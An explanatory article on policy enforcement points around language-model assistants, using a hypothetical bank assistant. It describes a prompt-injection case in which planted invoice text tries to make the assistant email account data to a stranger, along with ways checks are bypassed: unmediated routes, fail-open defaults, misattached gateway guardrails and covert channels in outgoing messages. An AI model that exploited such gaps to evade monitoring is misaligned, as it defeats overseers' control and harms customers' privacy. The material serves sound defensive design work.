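# Enforcement points in language-model systems: blocking, flagging and resistance to bypass

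## The path of a request and where it can be checked

An enforcement point is a component in the path of an interaction that carries out a policy decision. In a system built around a language model (a program that generates text in reply to the text it receives), most enforcement points are in the ordinary software around the model, which accepts a user's question, fetches documents, runs outside functions the model calls and displays the answer. Companies put checks there because a model is not guaranteed to follow written instructions.

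A check that finds a violation can block the item, modify it, hold it for human review, or flag it and let it through. Any check can be bypassed, meaning that a violation takes effect because it went around the check, got past it, or arrived while the check was not working. A check's position in the request path determines what information is available to it and what harm it can still prevent.

### One request, stage by stage

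Suppose a bank offers its customers an assistant that answers questions, looks up accounts and sends email. A logged-in customer asks why a hotel charged her card twice, and wants the explanation sent to her accountant.

The system can first check the request when her prompt arrives. At that point it has her words and the details of her session, which are enough to catch a request that openly breaks the rules or to mask a card number she typed by mistake. Her question is harmless, though, and nothing yet shows what the assistant will read, write or do in response.

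The software then retrieves two documents, the bank's page on disputed payments and an invoice that the hotel uploaded. A check can now examine text from outside the conversation, where it came from, and who is entitled to read it. A 2026 opinion article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes a similar case in which an employee asks an assistant for a summary and the search pulls in files that the employee has no clearance to read. A check should act before the model writes the summary. The invoice might also contain planted text telling the assistant to send account data to a stranger (prompt injection). A check can look for such text, but whether the model would obey it is still unknown at this stage.

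The software joins the bank's standing instructions, the conversation and the documents into one input for the model call. Only a check at this point can examine everything the model will read, including combinations whose parts look harmless on their own, but it cannot examine the output, which the model has not yet produced.

The answer usually streams, so the customer reads it while the model is still writing. A check on the stream covers only the words written so far, which may stop mid-sentence. The bank cannot take back text that has already reached her screen. It can instead check the full answer before showing it, but this delays the response.

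To look up the card payments, the model issues a tool call, a structured request to run an outside function with named arguments. This structure makes it easy to check some things, such as whether the account number in the call belongs to the person logged in. Other things are hard to check from the call alone. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that sends an email, given a recipient and a body. The call may be safe when the body draws only on a public document and unsafe when it draws on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. To distinguish these cases, a check needs the history of what influenced the call as well as the call itself.

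The tool result, here the customer's payment records, goes back into the model as new input, and the model runs again. A check on the original prompt does not cover these records. At this stage a check can examine the sensitive data itself but cannot determine where the model will put it. One customer request can go through this loop many times, so the assistant can have a series of inputs and outputs for a single request.

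The next thing to check is the outgoing message, including its recipient, body and attachments. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026), a preprint from a Chinese security company, defines the execution boundary as the last point at which a system can deny an action before it has an outside effect. As the paper notes, the final action may differ materially from the request that led to it, which is a good reason to check there even if earlier checks passed. For example, the model may have changed the address or added a statement after the customer approved a draft to her accountant. Evidence can also expire between approval and sending.

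The last place to check is the log, which can hold the entire chain, including the email as sent. A check there can draw on more information than any earlier one, but it comes too late to stop the email.

### Deciding and enforcing

Checking an item involves two jobs, reaching a verdict and carrying it out, and network engineers separated them long before language models. Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin (2000), in *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control*, were concerned with routers that reserve bandwidth for particular users. A router knew how much capacity it had left. Network managers wanted the decision to depend also on who was asking, for which application and at what time of day. The framework, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 2753, therefore puts a policy enforcement point on the router and a policy decision point, typically, on a separate server. An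 exchange between them runs as follows:

1. A message arrives that needs a decision, and the enforcement point turns it into a request.
2. The enforcement point may consult a local decision point on the same machine, which returns a partial result based on local rules.
3. The enforcement point sends the full request and the partial result to the main decision point, which applies its own policies and combines the results.
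4. The main decision point returns the final verdict, and the enforcement point must carry it out.

The enforcement point has to query the server even when a request carries no policy information. Otherwise a sender could escape control by leaving the information out. If the local result is a refusal, the enforcement point can stop there, but it must still report the refusal to the server. The server can revise a verdict at any time, which would let the bank's fraud team withdraw an assistant's permission to send email halfway through a conversation.

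OASIS, a standards consortium, built the same division into version 3.0 of XACML (2013), a language for writing access-control policies. XACML adds a policy information point, which supplies facts needed for the decision, such as the customer's registered email address. A verdict takes one of four values: Permit, Deny, Indeterminate or NotApplicable. It can come with an obligation, an operation that the enforcement point should also perform, such as writing an audit record. Someone has to decide in advance what the enforcement point does when it receives neither Permit nor Deny, for instance because the decision point timed out or lacked a fact.

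The split also lets one policy apply in several places. The bank's rule that account data may go only to the account holder or to someone she has named applies to document retrieval, the answer and the email function. Three teams could each code their own version of the rule. In its 2024 committee draft of XACML 4.0, OASIS describes this as current practice in large enterprises, where mail, remote access and other systems are each configured separately. Changing the policy then becomes expensive and unreliable, and a consolidated view of the safeguards in force is nearly impossible to get. If all three places use a shared decision point, the bank only has to change the rule once.

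Centralising also has drawbacks. Yavatkar and colleagues warn that sending every request to a remote server could cause long delays, and they suggest that policies which depend on local, fast-changing conditions may work better on the router itself. A streamed answer might need a verdict several times a second, so remote checks could delay it too.

A system can have a decision point but nothing that enforces its decisions. The ISACA article claims that many enterprises can score risk, classify data or detect anomalies, but the workflow continues anyway because they haven't connected an enforcement point to the live path. The article cites no survey, so "many" is one practitioner's impression. For example, the bank's classifier could rate the email to a stranger as highly suspicious and write the score to a dashboard, but have no way to stop the email.

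### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The standard for a trustworthy check comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of those people might be hostile despite having legitimate accounts. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which validates every reference by a program to data, another program or a device against a list of what the user may do. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. In the bank's table, the customer's session has "read" against her own account and an empty cell against everyone else's.

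Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the validating:

- It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker can simply alter it.
- The system must always invoke it. If some group of programs runs without it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Without that, nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

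The report applies these requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check was not always invoked. To read or write files, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the check suspended, even while working on the user's behalf. The operating system as a whole did not qualify as a reference monitor either. Its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely, and it was not safe from tampering, since several penetration exercises against it had already succeeded.

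The checks in the bank's assistant differ in how well they meet the same three requirements. A line in the model's standing instructions telling it never to reveal account data meets them poorly, because the planted text in an invoice enters the same input as that line, and no one can analyse a large model completely. A separate classifier, a model trained to label text as permitted or forbidden, does better. The bank can make sure that every email passes through it and that customers cannot alter it, but no one can analyse it completely either. A few lines of code that compare the recipient's address with a list could meet all three requirements, but they check only whether the address is on the list.

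Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), gave the "always invoked" requirement its usual name, complete mediation. The system must check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. It therefore needs a foolproof way of identifying where each request came from. They also called for scepticism towards any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier verdict, since the permission may have changed.

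All of these could happen in the bank example. After an outage, a recovery job might resend queued emails without passing them through the check. An engineer's maintenance console might call the email function directly. The system might reuse last month's approval of the accountant's address after the customer has changed accountants. In each case, the violation would happen even if the decision logic were flawless. Wu and colleagues also separate the decision logic from complete mediation, which they say their design does not establish. Whoever deploys the system has to ensure that no other route leads to the same effect.

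### Measuring errors

A check can misclassify items even when every item passes through it. Three rates measure how often this happens, and a hypothetical test of the bank's assistant shows how they differ. Testers plant hostile instructions in 50 documents and mix them with 1,000 ordinary ones. A classifier at the retrieval stage blocks 45 of the planted documents and 20 of the ordinary ones.

The true-positive rate is the share of violations that the check catches, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted items that the check wrongly treats as violations, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Five planted documents reach the model, which follows the instructions in three of them and sends three emails to the wrong person. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve their goal despite the defence, here 3 out of 50, or 6%.

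The attack success rate therefore measures the whole system, while the other two measure only the check. An attack that the classifier misses can still fail later. If the model ignores two in every five planted instructions, the attack success rate would be 60% with the classifier switched off, so the bank can credit the classifier only with the drop from 60% to 6%.

The practical effect of a 2% false-positive rate depends on how rare violations are. If one document in a thousand in live traffic carries planted instructions, then among 100,000 documents the classifier would catch 90 of the 100 hostile ones and also stop 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. About one stop in 23 would be correct.

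Anderson's point about "tiger teams", groups hired to break into a system, also applies to low measured rates. Such a team can reveal flaws, but if it finds none, the system's security remains unknown, because the result depends heavily on the team's skill and experience.

### Rules and classifiers

The classifier in that test is a statistical check. It turns text into a score and compares the score with a threshold that the bank chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more planted documents but also stops more ordinary ones. The classifier's errors are hard to predict. Two invoices with the same meaning but different wording can fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so an attacker who can try many wordings needs only one that scores below it.

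A deterministic check applies fixed rules to structured fields, such as "the account number in the tool call must match the session", so the same facts always give the same verdict. Palumbo and colleagues write their rules in Datalog, a logic language in which evaluation over a finite set of facts always ends and yields a single result. One of their rules blocks any action that sends sensitive information to an outside recipient and depends on untrusted input. The dependence can be indirect. If the email draws on a summary that drew on the invoice, it counts as influenced by the invoice.

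At the bank, this rule would stop the theft of account data through planted text. It would also stop the email the customer asked for, because her accountant is an outside recipient and the explanation draws on the hotel's invoice and contains her payment records. A deterministic check fails on every instance of a case its author did not foresee, until someone rewrites the rule. The bank could add a condition that lets the email through when the customer has confirmed that exact recipient and text. Palumbo and colleagues' language can express such approvals.

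A rule can list what a system permits or what it prohibits, and the choice affects how the rule fails. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended listing what is permitted and refusing everything else. A mistake in such a list tends to block something legitimate, and people soon complain, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed in normal use. An email function that sends only to confirmed addresses follows their advice. A filter that searches outgoing mail for known signs of fraud takes the riskier approach, as does nearly every classifier meant to recognise bad text.

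Rules also depend on the facts supplied to them. In Palumbo and colleagues' system, the guarantee holds only if those facts accurately describe what happened. Ordinary software can reliably record a fact such as "This file came from the hotel". "This paragraph discloses private information" is a judgement about language, and a system may have to get it from a classifier, which their design permits as an explicit choice. The rule is still applied correctly, but its input is sometimes wrong. The bank can check much of a tool call by rule alone because the call has named fields. The customer's prompt, the invoice and the streamed answer are mostly free text, so the bank has to rely much more on classifiers to check them.

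## Blocking, modifying, holding and flagging

An enforcement point can block, modify, hold or flag an item, or send the request to a different model. These responses differ in what is visible to the customer and the model, and in what can still go wrong.

The Amazon Bedrock Guardrails service checks the prompts and responses of applications built on Amazon's cloud platform, AWS. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists the service's three actions as block, mask and detect. Developers choose the actions for prompts and responses separately.

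### Blocking and masking

When a filter set to block finds a violation, Bedrock replaces the content with a preset message. The bank can block the customer's prompt before it reaches the model, or block the response after the model has written it. Either way, the customer sees only the preset message, and she can rephrase her question and try again.

A blocked tool call is different because the model usually carries on and may try another function or recipient. The block guarantees only that this one call had no effect. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, warn that restrictions can push an agent (a model that carries out a task by calling tools) towards paths nobody anticipated. In their scheme, a block ends the whole task.

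Mask replaces personal details with tags such as {NAME} or {EMAIL} and lets the rest through. AWS offers it only with the filters for sensitive information, which makes sense because violent passages often lack the clear boundaries of a card number. If the customer types her card number by mistake, the model can still answer her question without it. But masking could ruin the email to her accountant, who needs to know whose card the hotel charged. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025), Bedrock applied its policies to both prompts and responses before April 2025. The bank can now mask card numbers in prompts and block any response that contains one, though both actions work only on details the filter recognises.

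### Flagging and shadow mode

The detect action leaves the content unchanged and returns the finding in a trace, a technical record for the application. Nothing changes for the customer or the model. AWS gives the example of a violence filter at its highest strength, which blocks text even when the filter has low confidence that the text is violent. With the action set to "none", the trace shows that the filter detected violence with low confidence and took no action. A developer who wants to allow such text can lower the strength, repeat the test and switch to blocking once the results look right.

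Shadow mode means running a check on live traffic and only recording what it would have done. Kaptein and colleagues recommend it for every new policy because a policy that seems reasonable by itself can combine with existing ones to interrupt most useful work.

A flag can also be the permanent response, but then a person or program has to act on it. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes an interface that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check and never blocks or masks anything. The application has to compare the scores with its own thresholds and then block, retry or ask a person. The bank therefore has to build the enforcement point itself, since Amazon supplies only the decision point. If the bank only stored the scores, it would have the same gap that the ISACA article claims many enterprises have.

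### Holding and rerouting

A hold suits an item that a check cannot clear by itself, or an action too serious to leave to a program. The customer might see a notice that her email is waiting for approval, while the software suspends the model or lets it do other work. The email has not been sent, so a reviewer can still release, change or refuse it. The protection then depends on the reviewer. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a company's agents can generate more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that an overloaded reviewer may approve everything.

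Someone also has to decide what happens to a held action when no answer comes. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a design for controlling agents inside companies. Its "pause" ends when a condition is met or the time limit runs out, so an unanswered pause lets the email go unless a later check stops it. Its "defer" is safer in this respect because the system evaluates the action again when the deadline passes.

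Rerouting sends the request to a different model, perhaps one that refuses more often or has no tools. The customer still gets an answer, though it may be less useful, and the application may not tell her about the switch. The remaining risk depends on what the second model can do. Without an email function, it cannot email a stranger even if the planted text misleads it. If the bank chose it only because it refuses more often, its behavior is also unpredictable. The bank also has to decide how much of the conversation to pass on, since that may include the planted text.

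### What a monitor can enforce

How much a system can guarantee depends on which responses its monitor can use. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and reference monitors are of this kind. He showed that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

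- Each run of the program complies or fails to comply by itself, whatever other runs might have done.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing it does later can put that right.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three are "safety properties", a term from the theory of programs. A policy P is a safety property if every run σ that violates it has some step i such that σ[..i]τ violates P for every continuation τ, where σ[..i] is the run up to step i.

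Suppose the bank decides that once the assistant has read account data, it may not email any address that the customer has not confirmed. This is close to one of Schneider's own examples, a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor has to remember only one fact:

1. It starts in the state "no account data read", in which it permits every step.
2. When the assistant looks up the card payments, the monitor permits the lookup and moves to the state "account data read".
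3. In that state it permits every step except an email to an unconfirmed address.
4. If the assistant tries to send such an email, the monitor halts the run before the email leaves.

Halting is enough here because the violation is a lookup followed by a send, and nothing later could undo it. The guarantee also requires complete mediation, so, as Schneider notes, the definition of sending has to include every way the program can send a message.

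The rule is stricter than the bank's aim, which is to keep account data from leaking. An email leaks the data if its text would have been different had the data been different, and a monitor that observes a single run cannot establish that. Schneider showed that no halting monitor can enforce exactly this policy. Such a monitor can only enforce a stricter one, so the bank's rule will stop some harmless emails even if the bank implements it perfectly.

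A halting monitor also cannot make something happen. In Schneider's example, a seller must deliver after a customer has paid. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else, but it cannot make the seller deliver. No finite run proves a violation, because the seller could still deliver at the next step.

Monitors cannot enforce even some safety properties. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. One of the paper's policies requires delivery within three time units of a request. This is a safety property because a missed deadline shows after finitely many steps and cannot be repaired. The monitor can detect the violation but cannot prevent it, because it cannot stop time from passing. Another policy bans logins for a period after a failure.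 The monitor cannot prevent the failure, but it can enforce the policy by observing the failure and then refusing the logins.

Other policies need a monitor that can edit. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares four kinds of monitor, all of which can halt the program. A truncation automaton can only halt it. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. A good monitor's output must obey the policy, and a run that already obeyed the policy must keep its meaning.

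The bank might require an entry in a disclosure register for every email that contains account data. The entry gives the customer's reason and may come before or after the email. If the assistant calls the email function first, a monitor that can only halt has no good option. Letting the email go risks a run that ends without an entry, while halting may destroy a run that was about to comply. Dropping the email for good has the same drawback as halting. The monitor cannot add the entry itself either, because it doesn't know the customer's reason. An edit automaton can deal with the case as follows:

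1. It suppresses the email and keeps a copy.
2. If the assistant then writes the entry, the monitor releases both.
3. If the run ends without an entry, the email never leaves.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce any policy that a program can check on single, finite runs. In practice this is a hold, because the automaton suppresses everything until the run so far complies and then releases what it suppressed.

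That result does not account for the problems that delay can cause. If a monitor has to let each permitted action through before it considers the next, and the program may act in any order, editing can enforce only safety properties. Parts of the bank's assistant work like this. The payment lookup has to return data before the model can explain the charge, so the monitor cannot delay the lookup. The monitor can hold the email, provided the email function reports it as queued. If the function reported it as sent, the model might tell the customer that her accountant already has it.

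### Observing and intervening

Tallam separates mediation, in which the system observes a step and evaluates the policy, from enforcement, in which it changes what happens. One "reasoning plane" makes the decisions, and four others, for network, identity, endpoint and data, carry them out. The reasoning plane is present at seven points, from the forming of a plan to the sealing of the audit record. It has six ways to interrupt an agent:

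- **Pause** suspends it until a condition holds or time runs out.
- **Escalate** sends the decision to a person, a more authorised agent or an outside workflow.
- **Narrow** lets it continue with fewer permissions.
- **Modify** rewrites its plan, query, tool arguments or the result it receives.
- **Defer** makes an action wait for something specific, such as a security check on a device.
- **Rollback** returns it to an earlier checkpoint and tries to undo what it has done since.

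Tallam's list of six decisions omits plain blocking because Tallam treats it as a pause without end. One passage counts "allow" among the six, although the list omits it. In these terms, a flag is mediation without enforcement. Tallam claims that the six cover every decision such a system needs, but supports this with an informal argument, not a proof. The accompanying software tests only the core of the policy engine, not a full system with live agents.

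Observing steps that nobody intends to block is useful because some later decisions depend on earlier steps. In Palumbo and colleagues' example of the email function, a check placed only at that function has no record of what the agent read.

Kaptein and colleagues draw their main distinction by timing. In prospective mode, the policy engine evaluates each proposed action before it runs and can prevent it. In retrospective mode, it reads the logs afterwards and can only raise alerts. They regard retrospective mode as a fallback, for instance when a company uses an outside supplier's agent and gets logs but cannot intercept the agent's actions. The company can still prevent later harm by using findings from the logs to decide which agents may start new tasks.

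A prospective check set to flag could stop an action but lets it proceed. The flag prevents harm only if someone or something acts on it before the effect becomes irreversible. Suppose a check flags the hotel's invoice at noon, the assistant emails account data to a stranger four seconds later, and an analyst opens the alert at 12:20. The analyst can warn the customer but cannot recall the email. A refund, by contrast, might still have been reversible after twenty minutes. Tallam calls the execution boundary "action commit", and the design requires explicit permission for any irreversible action.

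Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, tested a system that inspects an agent's outgoing messages for hidden data, and measured the difference between detecting that data and blocking it. Some of the system's checks start in an audit mode that only logs. Metere ran 20 trials for each method of hiding data. For four methods, the system raised an alert every time in audit mode but reduced the hidden data that got through by 0%. When the same checks were enforced, the reduction was 100%. Metere built both the attacks and the defence, so the 100% may not hold against other attackers, but the 0% is more certain because the checks in audit mode changed nothing.

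### Combining several verdicts

One email may pass through several checks that disagree. In Metere's system, each check returns one of four decisions: pass, rewrite, delay or cancel. A single cancel stops the email, whatever the other checks return. Otherwise the system applies the rewrites one after another and adds up the delays. Flags alone never stop the email, however many there are. For the bank's email, one check might mask a card number, another might delay it two minutes so the customer can confirm the address, and a third might add 30 seconds because the assistant has sent several emails in a row. The email then leaves in masked form after two and a half minutes, unless a fraud classifier cancels it.

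Schneider's theory supports applying the strictest verdict when checks disagree, because halting monitors running together enforce all their policies, and stopping more runs can never break a safety property. A monitor that stops everything would satisfy every safety policy but be useless. False positives also accumulate. If five checks each wrongly stop 2% of harmless emails and their errors are independent, together they stop about 9.6% of them (1 − 0.98⁵).

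The order in which rewrites run matters. If one check masks an account number before a rule compares that number with the session, the rule has nothing to compare, but if the rule runs first, the final text goes unchecked. Metere's system cleans up the text, runs the detectors that measure its content, and only then makes changes that lose information.

Kaptein and colleagues combine scores instead of verdicts. Each policy j gives a probability πⱼ that the proposed action violates it, and the engine calculates

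v = 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ),

the probability that the action violates at least one policy. Depending on v, the engine lets the action pass, steers the agent (by adding a hint or asking for approval, for example) or blocks.

Many low scores can add up to a block. Seven policies at 10% each give a combined probability of 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, which exceeds a 50% threshold even though each policy is far below it. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that the tools to manage it don't exist yet. The formula also assumes that the policies are independent. If all seven react to the same unfamiliar address, the true probability could still be 10%. In their own software, Kaptein and colleagues use the scores only to indicate how serious a concern is, because they lack the data to calibrate the scores as probabilities.

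### Flagging against blocking

A check that blocks can log the same facts as one that flags, and Kaptein and colleagues note that a prospective engine produces an audit trail anyway. As a source of evidence, flagging's only advantage is that it shows what happens next. If the bank let a flagged run continue, it could find out whether the model obeys the planted text. It could learn much the same from a test copy of the assistant with a dummy email function, without risking a customer's data.

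Flagging also avoids interrupting people, which helps when most alarms are false. In flag mode, the hypothetical retrieval classifier described earlier would stop none of the 100,000 documents, but it would produce 2,088 alerts, only 90 of them correct. At three minutes each, reviewing those alerts would take about 104 hours. The false positives would therefore take up reviewers' time instead of interrupting customers. If the bank doesn't pay for reviewers, the 90 hostile documents reach the model and nobody follows up. Flagging also has the advantage of being silent, whereas a refusal shows an attacker which attempt failed.

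The main argument for blocking is that some effects are permanent. If a system emails private data to a stranger, even a good record of the email does not bring the data back. Blocking can also be legally necessary because, as Kaptein and colleagues point out, retrospective checks cannot satisfy a regulation that demands prevention.

Flagging is most useful when a later check can use the flag to decide whether to block an action. A flag on the hotel's invoice does not affect the customer if the assistant only goes on to explain the double charge. If the assistant then tries to email account data to an outside address, the check at the email function can block the email because of the flag, even if the message itself looks harmless. This works only if the email function has a check that can block and that receives the flag before the email is sent.

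## What counts as a bypass and how resistance is measured

Even if the bank puts a blocking check at the email function, an email that leaks account data can still avoid the check, pass it undetected, or arrive while it is down, too slow or out of date. Each of these three kinds of bypass needs a different test.

To find routes that miss the check, the bank needs to list every path to an outgoing email and prove or test that the check covers each one. To find out what the check wrongly passes, it needs testers who know how the check works and revise failed attempts (adaptive red-teaming). To find out what happens when the check breaks, engineers have to break it on purpose (fault injection). A good result on one of these tests is little evidence about the other two, because even a classifier that no tester can fool gives no protection on a route that skips it.

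### Going around the check

An agent can often produce the same effect by several routes. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, describe an agent that may grant access to a code repository. A check guards the dialog box for doing this, but an equivalent typed command changes the same records by a route that nobody registered. Their remedy is to prove coverage against a written inventory:

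1. The operator lists the effects that need protection, such as sending an email, and identifies the component that finally carries out each one (the sink).
2. Starting from each sink, the operator works backwards to every entry point that can trigger the effect.
3. The operator draws these routes as a directed graph and marks the enforcement points on it.
4. A program verifies that every path from an entry point to its sink crosses at least one enforcement point.

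Let C be the set of enforcement points and V(π) the set of components on a path π. The condition is that V(π) ∩ C ≠ ∅ for every path π from a registered entry point to its sink. Graph theorists call such a set a cut, because removing it separates the entry points from their sinks. If any entry point can still reach its sink after the enforcement points are deleted from the graph, a bypass exists.

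At the bank, the assistant reaches the mail server through the check, but the recovery job that resends queued emails after an outage might connect to the server directly. If it does, the job can still reach the server when the check is deleted from the graph, so the test fails. Working backwards from the mail server makes the job easier to find, because someone who started from the customer's screen might never think of it.

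Zhu and Wang built a reference system with 12 kinds of effect, each available through five interfaces, which makes 60 routes. They made 24 versions of it with one fault each. Five had a new connection that skipped the enforcement point, and others had a missing route or a route attached to the wrong sink. Their program rejected all 24 versions.

Zhu and Wang also calculated how weaker designs would handle 1,732 scenarios. A check on the graphical interface alone gave the right outcome in 576 of them, or 33.3%. A single policy shared by all five interfaces gave the right outcome in 1,440, or 83.1%. Of the 292 scenarios it got wrong, 96 involved an approval obtained on one interface and used on another, and 96 involved a change in the facts between approval and action. In the other 100, two individually permitted actions together caused a leak. The results show that applying the same policy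 to every route still leaves some gaps, but the percentages do not estimate how often such cases occur in practice, because Zhu and Wang chose the mix of scenarios.

The proof covers only the inventory. Zhu and Wang explicitly assume that the inventory matches the deployed system exactly, and they require the operator to repeat the exercise whenever a command, tool or sink changes. If nobody lists the recovery job, the graph passes the test but the emails still bypass the check. The bank can look for such omissions by comparing records. If the mail server sent 1,000 emails and the check logged verdicts on 997, at least three bypassed it.

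A check can also miss traffic because of its configuration. API7's *Guardrail Policy Behavior* documents a gateway, a program that relays an organisation's calls to models and can inspect them on the way. An operator has to attach each guardrail to some part of the traffic, and an unattached guardrail is valid but inspects nothing. A guardrail attached to a single model runs when an application calls that model by name, but not when the application calls a group that passes the request to the same model. A guardrail attached to all of a provider's models stops covering one of them once someone registers that model under its exact name, so a routine change can open a gap even if nobody edits the guardrail.

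Some gaps affect only part of a message. Apache APISIX's *ai-lakera-guard* describes another gateway's plug-in, which sends text to Lakera Guard, a commercial classifier service. When the model's response is only a tool call, the plug-in has no text to send and releases the response unscanned. At the bank, that tool call could be the email itself, with the recipient and body in its arguments.

A marker test can find gaps like this without a real attack. API7's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* has the operator block a made-up word and then send a request containing it, to confirm that the gateway refuses it. The bank could repeat this for every route and field, including tool arguments and retrieved documents, and the check isn't running wherever the word gets through.

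### Getting past the check

A marker test shows that the check runs, but the check may still miss a real violation. It can also be tested on a fixed set of known attacks, as in the hypothetical test with 50 planted documents. Such tests overstate robustness because the attacks weren't written to defeat this particular check, whereas a real attacker can study it and adapt.

Metere's work on hidden data in outgoing messages assumes an attacker who knows about the defence and can hide data by any method, but cannot change the monitor's code or configuration. One possible defence erases the part of an image where people most often hide data. It would score 100% on a set of images with data hidden there, but Metere points out that it does nothing against an attacker who has read the design and puts the data elsewhere.

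Adaptive red-teaming tries to reproduce this. Testers learn how the check works, try to bypass it, and adjust their approach after each result. Anthropic has tested its own classifiers this way. The bank could let its testers read the policy and see the classifier's scores, which most attackers could not do. If the testers still fail, that is better evidence of resistance than a failure by testers without that access.

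The bank also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teamers should prioritize clear product safety specifications over abstract social biases or ethical principles, and should work from realistic threat models. To calculate an attack success rate, the bank needs a yes-or-no answer for each attack. It can get one by checking whether account data reached an address that the customer had not confirmed, whereas people could disagree each time about whether the assistant behaved unethically.

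A realistic threat model also specifies what the attacker can do. Someone who uploads invoices may get one attempt a month and never see the assistant's reply, while a customer with a login can try repeatedly and read every refusal. Apache APISIX documents a plug-in whose refusals can list the kinds of violation the classifier detected, which would help an attacker decide what to change next. The documentation recommends leaving this setting off in production because it can expose details of the security policy.

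The attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts and the time they took. A team that succeeds once in 2,000 attempts has a success rate of 0.05%, but it has found a bypass that it may be able to reuse.

### Meeting a check that isn't working

When a check fails, the system can either let items through (fail open) or stop them (fail closed). The software around the check often determines which. Metere's monitor runs inside a host program that discards errors from its plug-ins so that a faulty plug-in cannot hold up messages. If a check signalled a block by throwing an error, the host would discard the error and send the message. Metere's code therefore catches the error first and, if the check is enforcing, converts it into an instruction to cancel the message.

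The same monitor mostly fails closed, but one stage fails open. That stage uses a model to rephrase the outgoing text, which destroys data hidden in the choice of words. If the model is unavailable, the monitor sends the original text.

The plug-in that Apache APISIX documents waits up to 5,000 milliseconds for a verdict by default. If the classifier service times out, cannot be reached or returns something unreadable, the plug-in blocks the request unless the operator has turned on "fail_open". API7's worked example waits 2,000 milliseconds and has separate settings for prompts and responses, both of which block by default. The operator can also remove the time limit, but then a slow service delays every customer.

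Microsoft made the opposite choice for its Azure OpenAI service. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request still completes, without filtering, if the content filter is down or too slow. The response has the usual success code, and the only sign of the failure is an error message in the part that reports the filter results. An application that doesn't check for this error will treat an unfiltered answer as one that passed the filter. The bank could make its own application fail closed by withholding any answer that carries the error, provided it waits for the full answer before displaying it.

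A system set to fail closed on one fault may still fail open on others. Cisco's *Fail modes* lists separate settings for a verdict that the software cannot interpret and for a gateway that it cannot reach. Both fail open by default, so an operator has to change both. The APISIX plug-in has a second setting for requests that it cannot recognise as AI traffic, and by default it lets these pass unchecked. API7's gateway forwards the original text if it cannot match the masked text returned by Amazon's service to the right parts of the conversation. A card number could then go out unmasked even though every setting with "fail open" in its name is off.

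Shadow mode can still block requests. In the APISIX plug-in, it changes only what happens to flagged requests, so the plug-in still blocks requests by default when it can't reach the classifier service. If a bank turned on shadow mode to avoid disturbing customers, an outage at the classifier service could still cut them off.

Documentation is a useful start, but fault injection shows what the whole system does when the classifier fails. Engineers can delay the classifier beyond its time limit, make it throw an error or return a verdict with a missing field, or cut the network connection, each time sending an item that the check should stop. They then check whether the email was sent, because a "blocked" log entry is weaker evidence than an empty outbox.

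A check can also respond normally while using an outdated policy or outdated facts. In Wu and colleagues' design for high-risk actions, evidence that is unknown, missing, expired or in conflict with other evidence cannot support permission. The system checks the conditions again when the agent uses the permission, and each permission works only once. In each of 100 trials, the researchers sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same permission, and exactly one succeeded. The bank could test its own system by approving the accountant's address, withdrawing the approval while an email is waiting, and then releasing the queue. Zhu and Wang ran a similar test on two versions of their software. They made 96 changes between approval and action on each version, and the software refused all 192 actions.

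Ordinary software tests may not reveal these failures. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal assistant that had run continuously since March 2026, with 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures during which no automated indicator showed a problem. In one, a component could not find a file it needed and fell back to an unfiltered mode for five days. It wrote a line to the log, but nobody read it, and the component's tests passed because they used the same wrong file location as the code. Separately, 67 checks could not have found anything because they had been running empty strings for months.

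A person looking at the assistant's output eventually noticed about 70% of the silent failures. This figure comes from a single system and may not hold elsewhere. Wu also counted only incidents that had a silent phase, which excludes failures that the automated checks caught at once. The 67 empty checks are still a good reason to use what Wu calls sabotage validation, in which engineers deliberately cause each violation to confirm that its check fires.

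Even rare failures can matter. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of violations when it runs, but times out on 0.5% of requests and then fails open. It catches

0.995 × 0.99 = 0.985,

or 98.5% of all violations. The drop looks small, but the number of missed violations rises by half, from 10 in every 1,000 to about 15. If the classifier fails closed instead, the system stops 99.0% of violations, but it also stops 500 of every 100,000 harmless requests for no reason.

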